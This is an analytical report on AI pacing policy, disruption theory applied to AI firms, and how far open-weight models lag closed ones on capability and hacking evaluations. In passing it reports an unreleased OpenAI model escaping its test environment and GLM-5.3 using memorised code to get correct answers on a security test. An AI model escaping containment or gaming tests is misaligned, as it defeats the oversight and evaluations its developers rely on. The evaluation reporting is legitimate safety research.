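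Another of Anthropic's promises does better in the same model. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Doing this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei recommends, would delay the first by about 2 months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the model for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They explain that the gains are modest because research continues during the wait with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

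These figures all come from one model of a process that nobody has observed, and Lifland describes wide uncertainty around the medians, so comparing the measures is more useful than any single number. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a rule moving computing power away from capabilities research, with a 15% cap from January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, the point at which AI improves itself very quickly, by about a year. Slowing research itself seems to gain far more time than pausing one large training run.

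The estimate of 2 to 3 days is therefore weak evidence about outsiders, because it mostly reflects the research that continued inside Anthropic. If Anthropic had stopped that research too, other frontier developers would still have been only a few months behind, and they would probably have limited the benefit of stopping long before a small laboratory or an independent group could. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI had paused its own frontier training that August, after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. When two leaders pause at different times, each can catch up while the other is paused. Pilz and colleagues expect even a coordinated pause to work only while few actors have the dangerous capability.

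Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, and believes companies can build AI safely if they slow down enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants an international agreement.

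Restraint by the leaders may still slow some of the groups behind them. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that if American companies had less capable models, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. The same would apply to any smaller group that depends on the leaders' outputs or publications, but not to the researchers Byrnes has in mind, who would be developing their own method.

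## What industrial history shows about disruption by outsiders

Since the 1990s, business schools have taught the theory of disruptive innovation, or disruption for short, which holds that a small newcomer can overtake a rich, well-run company. Commentators now apply it to AI companies. If newcomers regularly displaced leading firms, a safety plan that relied on today's leaders would soon be relying on the wrong companies. Researchers who have checked other industries find that this happens less often than the theory's popularity suggests. But they studied markets, so their findings don't rule out an outsider building something dangerous while the leading companies keep all their customers.

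### The disk-drive makers

Clayton Christensen, a Harvard Business School professor, based the theory of disruption on the history of hard disk drives. In *The Innovator's Dilemma*, Christensen (1997) recalls a friend's remark that geneticists study fruit flies because the flies are born, mature and die within a day. Disk-drive companies were similarly short-lived by business standards. Over a few decades, the disks shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches, and each size brought in a new set of firms. Desktop computers used 5.25-inch drives in the 1980s and 3.5-inch drives in the 1990s. Firms that made only 5.25-inch drives had disappeared by the turn of the century, according to *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013).

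A new, smaller disk drive usually stored less than existing ones, so the leading companies' best customers didn't want it. But it was light and rugged, which suited buyers with other needs, and the small drives later improved until mainstream customers could use them too. *Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) describes this pattern, in which established companies did well when an innovation improved what their customers already valued, such as capacity, and new companies did well when it offered a different mix of qualities.

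The theory has four main elements: incumbents steadily improve their product, they overshoot by making it better than customers can use, they fail to respond to a cheaper or simpler rival although they could, and they eventually flounder.

Christensen argued that established firms fail because of sensible management, whereas earlier scholars had mostly blamed obsolete skills. Managers at large companies prefer projects with high expected margins and large markets of identifiable customers, and a crude product for the bottom of the market has neither. When a new company selling such a product improves it and moves up a tier, the established firm can often make more money by concentrating on its most demanding customers than by competing to keep its least profitable ones.

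Christensen and others later revised the theory to deal with cases that didn't fit. Some incumbents survived by setting up a separate business unit that was free to pursue the new product. Some entrants sold to people who hadn't bought that kind of product before, as Sony did when it sold transistor radios to teenagers. Christensen and colleagues also came to think that whether an innovation is disruptive depends on a firm's business model. The internet hurt shops, for example, but it helped catalogue retailers do more of what they already did. These revisions probably made the theory more accurate, but they made it harder to test, because an analyst now has to judge each firm's business model before deciding whether the theory applies.

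### Experts on the theory's own examples

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory of disruptive innovation on 77 cases that its inventor, Christensen, had chosen for *The Innovator's Dilemma* and a second book, written with Michael Raynor. For their 2015 article in MIT Sloan Management Review, *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, they surveyed and interviewed 79 experts, at least one for each case, and didn't mention disruption until the end of the conversation. They asked whether firms in the industry had been improving, whether those firms had improved faster than most customers could absorb, whether they could have made a simpler and cheaper product at a profit, and whether the leaders had floundered, for example by losing a significant share of the market.

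| Element | Cases without it, of 77 | Example of a case without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steady improvement by incumbents | 24 | Local butchers were using tools and methods that had not changed for decades |
| Overshoot of customers' needs | 60 | Users of local computer networks found ways to use each increase in speed |
| Ability to respond | 30 | American law schools risked their accreditation if they taught too much online |
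| Failure of incumbents | 29 | Credit scoring supported what business lenders already did |

Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four elements. Salesforce, Amazon and the accounting program QuickBooks were among the good fits.

Only seven cases fitted the whole theory, mainly because overshoot was rare. Experts found it in just 17 cases, so no more than 17 could have fitted. If the four elements had occurred independently at the rates in the table, four or five cases would have had all of them by chance. Seven is only slightly more, which is weak evidence that the elements belong to a single process.

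The method has some weaknesses. Many cases must have rested on one person's judgement about events decades earlier. The question about overshoot was also stricter than the theory, because it was about most customers, while Christensen and Raynor wrote about customers in any given tier of the market. And the count of seven doesn't show how often incumbents failed when the first three conditions were present, which is what a manager would want to know. However, when experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that supported Christensen's theory.

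King was already a critic of the theory. He had published two earlier tests of it with Chris Tucci, as Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory* notes. The journal later printed responses in *Debating Disruptive Innovation*. Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School objected that more than 40 articles had already tested or challenged the theory, that the theory has more than four elements, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. The lawyer Martin Bienenstock also disputed the findings. Ezra Zuckerman of MIT suggested that supporters and critics might both be emphasising the wrong parts of the theory.

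The complaint about the number of experts is fair, but the one about missing elements doesn't help the theory much, because adding conditions can't increase the number of cases that meet all of them.

Supporters can point to some successful predictions. Christensen and colleagues report that in one set of forecasts for six industries, events matched the theory in four. Raynor tested the theory on 48 new ventures inside the chipmaker Intel, about 10% of which survived. Researchers who didn't know the outcomes used the theory to predict them and did better than chance. Business students made better predictions after a basic lesson in the theory. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was small and that a venture's survival is only a rough stand-in for market leadership.

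Other predictions failed. Christensen and a co-author warned in the 1990s that drive makers who stayed with the 2.5-inch format would lose to rivals with 1.8-inch drives. By 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives any more. Christensen and Raynor also expected ultrasound to displace X-rays and similar imaging, but better X-ray methods and MRI confined it to specialised uses.

King and Baatartogtokh offer several other explanations for why incumbents lose, and one is particularly relevant to AI. In at least 30% of the cases, new infrastructure or demographic change set off a rush into a market. After the Second World War, for instance, new American highways attracted hundreds of restaurant chains. Established chains joined in and often chose well, but the newcomers could try many more ideas between them, and McDonald's was one of the few that found an excellent one. Incumbents can therefore lose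 to a large group of newcomers without being slow or short-sighted, and the same reasoning applies to the many AGI builders in Bergal's scenario.

### Where new products and technologies come from

A collection of famous failures can't show how often leaders fail, because it leaves out the leaders that didn't. Chandy and Tellis (2000), in *The Incumbent's Curse?*, tried to avoid this problem by choosing product categories before identifying the innovators. They selected categories of consumer durables and office products that sold more than a million units in 1994 and traced them as far back as 1851. Three experts rated how different each innovation's technology was and how much better it served customers. This left 53 radical innovations with reliable records.

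Newcomers, meaning firms that had not sold the previous generation of the product, introduced 53% of the radical innovations studied. Their share fell from 73% before the Second World War to 26% after it. The share from firms with fewer than 2,500 employees fell from 83% to 26% between the same periods.

Chandy and Tellis suggest that technology became more complex, which favoured firms with money and laboratories, and that large firms learned to behave more like small ones. The Japanese watchmaker Hattori-Seiko, for example, had two divisions compete to develop new products, which led to the first commercial quartz watch in 1969. Frontier AI models are also complex and expensive to train, so the post-war figure is probably the better guide. But that figure rests on only about two dozen innovations, all in categories that went on to sell in large numbers, so the sample excludes products that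 mattered a great deal to only a few buyers.

Sood and Tellis (2010), in *Demystifying Disruption*, studied what happened after 36 new technologies entered seven markets: lighting, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording, painkillers and data transfer. They included every technology firms had ever sold in those markets, successful or not. They estimated the hazard of disruption, which is the chance that it happens in a given year if it hasn't already.

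Their definitions distinguish three events that people often confuse. A new technology makes a "lower attack" if it performs worse than the leading technology when it enters the market, as Christensen's disruptive products do. Technology disruption happens when the new technology's performance overtakes the old one's. Firm disruption happens when a company using the new technology gains a larger market share than the previous leader.

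Incumbents introduced 53% of the technologies that started out worse, although under the theory entrants should dominate this group. Only 12% of those technologies were initially cheaper than what they competed with. Incumbents were also significantly more likely than entrants to cause both technology disruptions and firm disruptions. Entrants making a lower attack, the pattern Christensen made famous, accounted for 8% of technology disruptions and 25% of firm disruptions. The percentages imply that there were only about eight firm disruptions in all, so the 25% represents two cases.

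The evidence fit the theory better on price, since disruption was more likely when a new technology entered the market at a lower price than the old one. That supports people who worry about cheap AI, but the study defines a technology as a product platform built on its own scientific principle. An LED lamp is therefore a different technology from a light bulb, while a better light bulb is only an improvement. A cheap language model from a new company might not count as a new technology under this definition, though Byrnes's brain-like learning method would be more likely to.

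Igami's study of disk drive manufacturers worldwide from 1981 to 1998 explains why incumbents delay even when they could move first. Across successive generations of drives, only about half of the incumbents ever moved to the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. Igami built a model in which each firm decides every year whether to enter, leave, continue with the old drive or introduce the new one. The model includes the cost of switching, the wish to get ahead of rivals, and cannibalisation, in which a firm's new product takes sales from its old one. Igami then removes each motive in turn to measure how much it contributes to the delay.

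Cannibalisation explained at least 51% of the gap between incumbents and entrants, even though incumbents could develop the new drives more cheaply. Much of what looked like blindness or bureaucracy may therefore have been a reasonable business decision. Disruption also doesn't necessarily spread power widely. Igami and Uetake (2016) report that about a dozen global drive makers had consolidated into three over the previous 20 years.

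Economists have also tried to measure newcomers' contribution to the whole American economy. In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) used employment records for all private businesses outside farming from 1983 to 2013 to infer innovation, which they could not observe directly. In their model, a firm grows a little when it improves its own product and a lot when it takes over a competitor's, which makes the competitor shrink. They therefore took small changes in employment as evidence of firms improving their own products, and large changes as evidence of displacement.

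In a 2018 version of their paper, Garcia-Macia and colleagues attributed 32.5% of productivity growth between 1983 and 1993 to firms less than five years old, but only 20.8% between 2003 and 2013. Between the two periods, the share from incumbents improving their own products rose from 59% to 73%. These estimates depend heavily on the model. Klenow and Li (2020), in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, used similar data but looked at how firms open, close and expand individual plants, and they credited firms up to five years old with almost half of growth. Klenow worked on both papers, so the difference probably comes from the method. In both papers, most growth comes from firms improving their own products.

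### When incumbents answer late

None of these studies easily explains incumbents that appear to be losing and then recover. *Disruptive Timing*, a paper in *Management Science*, presents a mathematical model of such cases. In the model, an entrant chooses when to introduce a new technology, and an incumbent chooses whether and when to adopt it. The technology improves on its own as science and components advance, and each firm also learns from using whichever technology it has chosen. An incumbent that switches loses what it learned about the old technology and pays a fixed cost.

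In this model, incumbents are in most danger when the new technology improves fairly slowly. They keep getting better at the old technology, which makes switching less attractive every year, and by the time the new one is clearly superior they have too much to give up. If the new technology improves quickly, an incumbent with low switching costs will eventually adopt it. The incumbent may deliberately wait, lose part of the market for a while and then share it with the entrant, which the paper calls "passing disruption". If switching costs are low enough, the incumbent may respond immediately, as the stockbroker Charles Schwab did when it dropped trading commissions to compete with Robinhood.

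The paper suggests Google as a possible example of passing disruption. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017, but OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and reached more than 100 million users in two months. Moving search to the new technology immediately would have cost Google much of its advertising profit, so waiting may have been rational. An observer could not have told at the time whether Google was failing or waiting, because both look the same until the incumbent responds. Google is one of the leading frontier developers at the end of 2026, which better fits the view that it was waiting.

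The paper offers only a model with some illustrations, and doesn't claim to prove why any of these companies acted as they did. But its result about speed counts against the simple prediction that fast progress in AI will displace the current leaders, because fast progress gives an incumbent with money and skill a good reason to adopt what the newcomer is doing.

### Do AI companies fit the theory?

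Gautam Mukunda, whom Clayton Christensen mentored, thinks Christensen's theory of disruption applies to AI. "If the theory applies anywhere, it's here," he wrote in a February 2026 Bloomberg column that Advisor Perspectives republished. His argument starts with costs. OpenAI had pledged to spend $1.4 trillion on data centres and projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, and Meta had offered individual researchers packages worth $200 million. A company selling last year's level of capability can avoid most of these costs and charge far less.

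**Steady improvement** is the easiest element of the theory to accept. One professor told King and Baatartogtokh that students should check whether the incumbents are steadily improving before calling anything a disruption. Leading AI companies are improving unusually fast, whereas the incumbents in many of the theory's supposed examples, such as the local butchers, were not steadily improving at all.

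**Overshoot** is much less certain. Mukunda's main example is GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that some users found warmer than its successor. OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025, gave in to protests, and later retired it. About 800,000 people, or 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million users, were still choosing it every day. Mukunda thinks these users had no use for more intelligence. But they were a tiny minority, they wanted a different personality more than a cheaper product, and the model they wanted came from OpenAI itself.

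Some of Mukunda's other evidence counts against overshoot. He gives Claude tasks that would have been unthinkable a year earlier and uses ten times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. He also cites an OpenAI report that customers' use of tokens grew 320-fold in 2025. Customers for computer networks in King and Baatartogtokh's study likewise kept finding uses for extra speed. Mukunda replies that the theory requires only most of the market to be satisfied, even if the most demanding customers always want more. That is a fair reading of Christensen, and many people who want a summary or a simple answer may already be satisfied, but the loyalty of a few hundred thousand users of one chatbot isn't enough to establish that satisfied customers are the majority.

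If a model is already good enough to help a novice make a particular weapon, a more intelligent one may add little for that purpose. Frontier models could therefore exceed what an attacker needs long before they satisfy paying customers.

**Ability to respond** depends on the kind of product. Frontier developers can make small, cheap models, as OpenAI did with o1-mini and its open-weight release of August 2025. They also have less reason than the disk-drive makers to protect an old product, since they regularly replace their own models. They could still be reluctant to publish a strong open-weight model, because customers might run it themselves instead of paying for access. Mukunda adds that matching the prices of cheap rivals would increase frontier developers' losses.

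A careful developer can't offer a capable model without safeguards. If its own policy or the law requires filters, it has to leave customers who want such a model to others. American law schools were in a similar position when accreditation rules limited their online teaching, and King and Baatartogtokh counted such legal barriers as an inability to respond. The restriction on AI developers exists for a good reason, but it also means that the customers who most need watching are the most likely to go elsewhere.

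Even a successful response could make oversight worse. A developer that loses business to open-weight models might keep its market by publishing its own best weights or relaxing safeguards that annoy customers. Relaxing safeguards would not necessarily break a promise, because several companies' policies include clauses about competitors.

The incumbents have not failed so far. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are still among the leading developers at the end of 2026. Mukunda's figures show that the leaders spend enormous sums they may never earn back, but a company can lose money for years without losing its position. He also accepts that Christensen's theory may not apply if one of the companies builds AGI, because it describes gradual improvement. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion around the time he wrote. He thinks their confidence is misplaced, and he may turn out to be right about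 profits.

AI therefore clearly fits the first element and partly fits the third, but it fits the second and fourth only if one accepts a forecast. This fit is weaker than Mukunda suggests, though it would not be unusual among the theory's examples.

### Losing customers and losing control

Suppose the frontier developers keep all their customers for the next five years, but in the third year a small laboratory publishes a model that can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. A researcher counting market shares would record no disruption. If the laboratory gave the model away, it might barely appear in sales or employment statistics, however many people downloaded it. Yet the frontier developers' tests, filters and account bans would have done nothing to stop it from spreading.

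Suppose a new company takes half of OpenAI's customers, spends as much on training, and tests its models just as carefully. Christensen would recognise this as the fall of an incumbent, at least if the new company had started with a cheaper and simpler product. But oversight would hardly suffer, because the new company would cross the compute thresholds in Europe and California, and regulators would add it to the few companies they already oversee.

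Market displacement can therefore happen without a failure of oversight, and vice versa. Displacement requires many customers to change supplier, but oversight can fail because of a single model outside the rules, if the model is capable enough and someone who would misuse it gets access. A model with a thousand users might threaten oversight more than the most popular model in the world.

Sood and Tellis provide some evidence that a new technology can outperform the old one without producing a new market leader. Of the technologies that entrants introduced, 57% overtook the old technology in performance, but only 16% led to a new market leader. Changes in market leadership also happened roughly ten years later than changes in which technology performed best. Someone watching only for a new market leader in lighting or computer memory would usually have missed the moment when the new technology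 became better.

The cases that don't fit Christensen's theory may be the most worrying for oversight. In more than a third of King and Baatartogtokh's examples, the incumbents were not displaced, and often the newcomer continued alongside them or served different customers. The market leaders survive in such cases, but a lasting alternative supplier remains outside any plan that depends on the leaders' safeguards.

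Commercial studies also pay little attention to followers. Chandy and Tellis counted only the first firm to sell each radical innovation. They thought including later entrants would make incumbents look even better, because large firms often enter a market soon after another firm opens it. In AI, a follower can matter as much as the pioneer, because a later copy without filters creates a new risk.

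### What base rate the studies supply

A base rate is how often something has happened in similar cases, and forecasters start from it before considering the details of a new case. The table shows how much the base rate depends on what researchers count. In the first two studies, an entrant is any firm new to the market, while in the others it is a firm no more than about five years old.

| Study | What it counts | Entrants' share |
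| --- | --- | --- |
| Chandy and Tellis | First sale of a radical product, after the Second World War | 26% |
| Sood and Tellis | New technology overtaking the old one in performance | 50% |
| Sood and Tellis | Firm with a new technology overtaking the market leader | 38% |
| Garcia-Macia and colleagues | Productivity growth, 2003–2013 | 21% |
| Klenow and Li | Growth, 1982–2013 | Almost half |

These results suggest that commercial forecasts should start by assuming an incumbent is at least as likely as a newcomer to introduce the next important technology. An unknown firm rarely destroys a large incumbent with a cheap, inferior product, so a prediction that OpenAI or Google will fall this way needs evidence specific to AI.

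The finding that incumbents usually lead offers little protection when a single exception matters. Suppose five dangerous capabilities appear over the next few years, and each has a 26% chance of appearing first at a newcomer. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does is 78%. Even at 5% each, the probability is 23%. This calculation is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that AI capabilities follow the same pattern as office products.

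The 26% figure may be too high for frontier training, which needs thousands of expensive chips. It may also overstate the threat from outsiders because some newcomers would still be covered by safety rules. Sood and Tellis count RCA, a large electronics company, as an entrant because it had not sold lighting before it introduced LEDs. A similar company moving into AI could have a safety policy and use enough compute to cross a regulatory threshold. But the figure may be too low when groups can build on someone else's model through fine-tuning and distillation, and it excludes outsiders who reach the capability second.

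None of these studies measures the rate at which outsiders acquire a capability the leaders already have, or how many of those outsiders act without safeguards. An estimate would have to start with AI models themselves, by measuring how long outsiders take to match the leaders on abilities that could do harm.

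## Measurements of how far open-weight models trail

Two government institutes and several research groups have tried to measure how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, and their estimates range from 3 to 10 months. All fall within the 3 to 12 months given in the Singapore Consensus, but a company that needs to repair its software could do far more in 10 months than in 3.

### Turning scores into months

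A capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of performance and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers measure it by giving both kinds of model the same tests, finding the first closed model that did at least as well as a given open-weight model, and subtracting the closed model's release date from the open-weight model's.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kimi K2.6, for example, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored slightly lower, at 150.0, in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher, at 153.5, on 18 November 2025. Measured from Gemini 3 Pro, the lag was 153 days, or about five months.

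A small change in Kimi K2.6's score would have changed its estimated lag a lot. If it had scored two points lower, it would have matched GPT-5, and the lag would have been more than eight months. Two more points would have matched it with GPT-5.2, from December, and reduced the lag to just over four months. Epoch's uncertainty range for the score is almost 11 points wide. An estimate from any single model is therefore rough, and an average over several models is more reliable.

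A lag also describes the past. It gives the age of the closed models that open ones have already matched, while a defender would prefer to know when somebody will match today's best closed model. Researchers can't estimate that from this year's closed models alone, because only the quick matches have happened so far.

### The main estimates

In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag on its general index at three months. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a lag of four months, or 8 points on the index, for the period since January 2026. The 8-point gap suggests a longer lag, because it is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The two measures can differ because the frontier moves in jumps, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely too heavily on the four-month figure.

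*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. AISI gave two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.AI and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 70 short tasks, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. The easiest tasks suited people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest required ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which had come out five months before it.

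AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got only as far on it as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI concludes that the lag is now 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months its internal tests had shown for most of 2025.

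The evidence that the gap has narrowed is stronger for short tasks than for simulated networks. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not the best at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek therefore trailed the best models by at least seven months on that test. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

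The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2 in the same month. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts the model level with GPT-5.2 in overall ability and with Opus 4.6 in hacking. Based on the models' release dates, GLM-5.2 trails by about six months overall and about four months in hacking.

CAISI had to compare models that did not all have results on the same tests. It used item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks each model solved. In the simplest version, a model of ability *a* solves a task of difficulty *d* with probability 1 / (1 + 10^((*d* − *a*)/400)). An extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. For example, a model that solves a task half the time has odds of 1 to 1, so a model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1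 and solves it about 91% of the time.

Epoch has since built a separate index for hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a similar lag of about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

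The longest estimate comes from two researchers' analysis of 17 tests, posted on a forum in 2026. For each test, they measured the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model passing the same score. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several scores in September 2024 that DeepSeek's R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. From about 110 such comparisons, they estimated a recent lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. In both groups, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

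| Source | Date | What it measures | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index | 3 |
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General index | 4 |
| Forum analysis | 2026 | Nine public tests | 4–6 |
| Forum analysis | 2026 | Eight private tests | 8–10 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 |
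| AISI | 2025 | Hacking, internal tests | 6–10 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, short tasks | 4–5 |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated networks | Almost 7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking index | 6–7 |

### Why the estimates differ

Public tests probably make open-weight models look more capable than they are. Once a test is on the internet, its answers can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can also train on very similar tasks. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 fit this explanation. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of repairing real software, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

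Part of that difference may be due to PortBench being harder, since good models get similarly high scores on an easy test. But Z.AI had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than Opus 4.6, which is older than both, on CAISI's own uncontaminated software test.

Closed models also benefit when a test uses material they saw in training. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, asked the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find flaws that its researchers had planted in open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used code it remembered from training in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same.

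The private tests in the forum analysis may understate what Chinese models can do, because people who want to keep their questions secret often run these models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Many of the older scores came from the developers themselves. The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.7 decide which comparisons were fair enough to count, though they overruled it in several cases. The estimate of 8 to 10 months could therefore be somewhat too long, just as the estimate of 4 to 6 months is probably too short. The researchers suspect, though they call this speculation, that the lag in everyday work is even longer, because large closed developers have more customers to learn from and less need to chase test scores.

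The lag also depends on the length of the task. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds GLM-5.2 technically comparable to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on short, well-defined tasks. On attacks with many dependent stages, it often completed the first stage and then got stuck, and it finished none of these attacks. The lag on short tasks is probably the better guide to what a skilled criminal gains, because that person can take over when the model stalls. The lag on long tasks matters more for novices, who can't take over.

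All these estimates measure the lag from a model's release, but closed developers also have unreleased models. Tech Jack Solutions, summarizing Epoch's May finding second-hand, says the true lag may exceed four months for this reason. Selected partners had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026 while the public did not, so the lag behind that model depends on whether it is measured from partner access or public access.

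The measured gap also depends on which closed model a researcher uses for comparison. Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* describes a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, or exploits. Mythos Preview achieved the most serious outcome with 18 different flaws, while GPT-5.5 achieved it with one. Both were leading models released in April 2026. An open-weight model that achieved it with five flaws would be ahead of GPT-5.5 but still far behind Mythos Preview.

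A similar disagreement affects the most recent estimate, from Epoch. It implies that GLM-5.3 matches models released six to seven months earlier, in January or February 2026, about when Anthropic released Opus 4.6. But AISI and CAISI had already rated the older GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking. Either GLM-5.3 hardly improved on GLM-5.2, which other tests contradict, or Epoch's index ranks these models differently from the two institutes. The change from AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months in July to Epoch's 6 to 7 months in October is therefore no evidence that the lag grew.

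### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together before then. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it clearly stronger than GLM-5.2 and clearly weaker than the best closed models.

One of the tests was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in a component of the Chrome browser. It grades how serious a result a model can achieve with each flaw, and the highest grade is for being able to run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the overall scores as 32% for Kimi K3 and 76% for the leading American models.

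The result on The Last Ones, the simulated network, was less reassuring. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models, but it finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The strongest closed models finish in six or seven attempts out of ten. The Last Ones has no defenders, and its designers deliberately built a route through it, so UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small and weakly defended networks once somebody has given it access. They call their results preliminary because Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests.

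Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August, a month after Kimi K3. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that it scored 54% on ExploitBench in the company's own tests, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI had measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 57% in July, and the newer Mythos 5 scored 78%. If those figures are comparable, then within about four months an open-weight model had nearly reached the level of Mythos Preview, the closed model that alarmed American officials in April.

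Z.AI's and CAISI's results may not be fully comparable, since they ran the test separately. But outsiders have confirmed a large improvement. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 long attack scenarios at least once, while GLM-5.2 had completed none. Closed models had begun to make that kind of progress about eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2.

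Anthropic's researchers came to a similar view of the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare it directly with Mythos Preview and write that the models they had expected to follow "have now arrived". Anthropic sells closed models, so it has an interest in making open ones look dangerous, but the Japanese result and Irregular's support the same conclusion.

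GLM-5.3's lag varies a great deal even within hacking. Z.AI reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws, slightly above Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On a timed test of building attacks, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks while Mythos 5 completed 247, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

Moonshot had another model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, ready by the autumn, with its weights due in November. Shortly before then, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) noted in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that Moonshot's early figures suggested the model might be better than GLM-5.3 at building attacks. A developer's own scores need checking, as Z.AI's description of GLM-5.2's coding showed.

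### Cheaper attempts

A model that is several months behind can still be attractive if it costs much less. AISI compared the developers' advertised prices for the open-weight models with those for older closed models of similar ability.

| Comparison | Closed model | Open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long run on a simulated network | Opus 4.6: about $85 | GLM-5.2: $46 |
| Long run on a simulated network | Opus 4.5: about $85 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $1.19 |
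| Short task that both always solve | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| Short task that both always solve | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro: $0.28 |

GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much as its closed counterpart, or a little less. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost between a seventieth and a fortieth as much. AISI didn't run the open-weight models on their developers' services, so other users' costs may differ.

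For the price of one long run with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make about 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about 97% of the time. If the model can't do one of the required steps, all 71 would fail. Low prices therefore help most with attacks that a model sometimes completes, such as The Last Ones, where Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts. They would have helped little with reaching the top level of ExploitBench, which Kimi K3 didn't reach on any of the 41 flaws.

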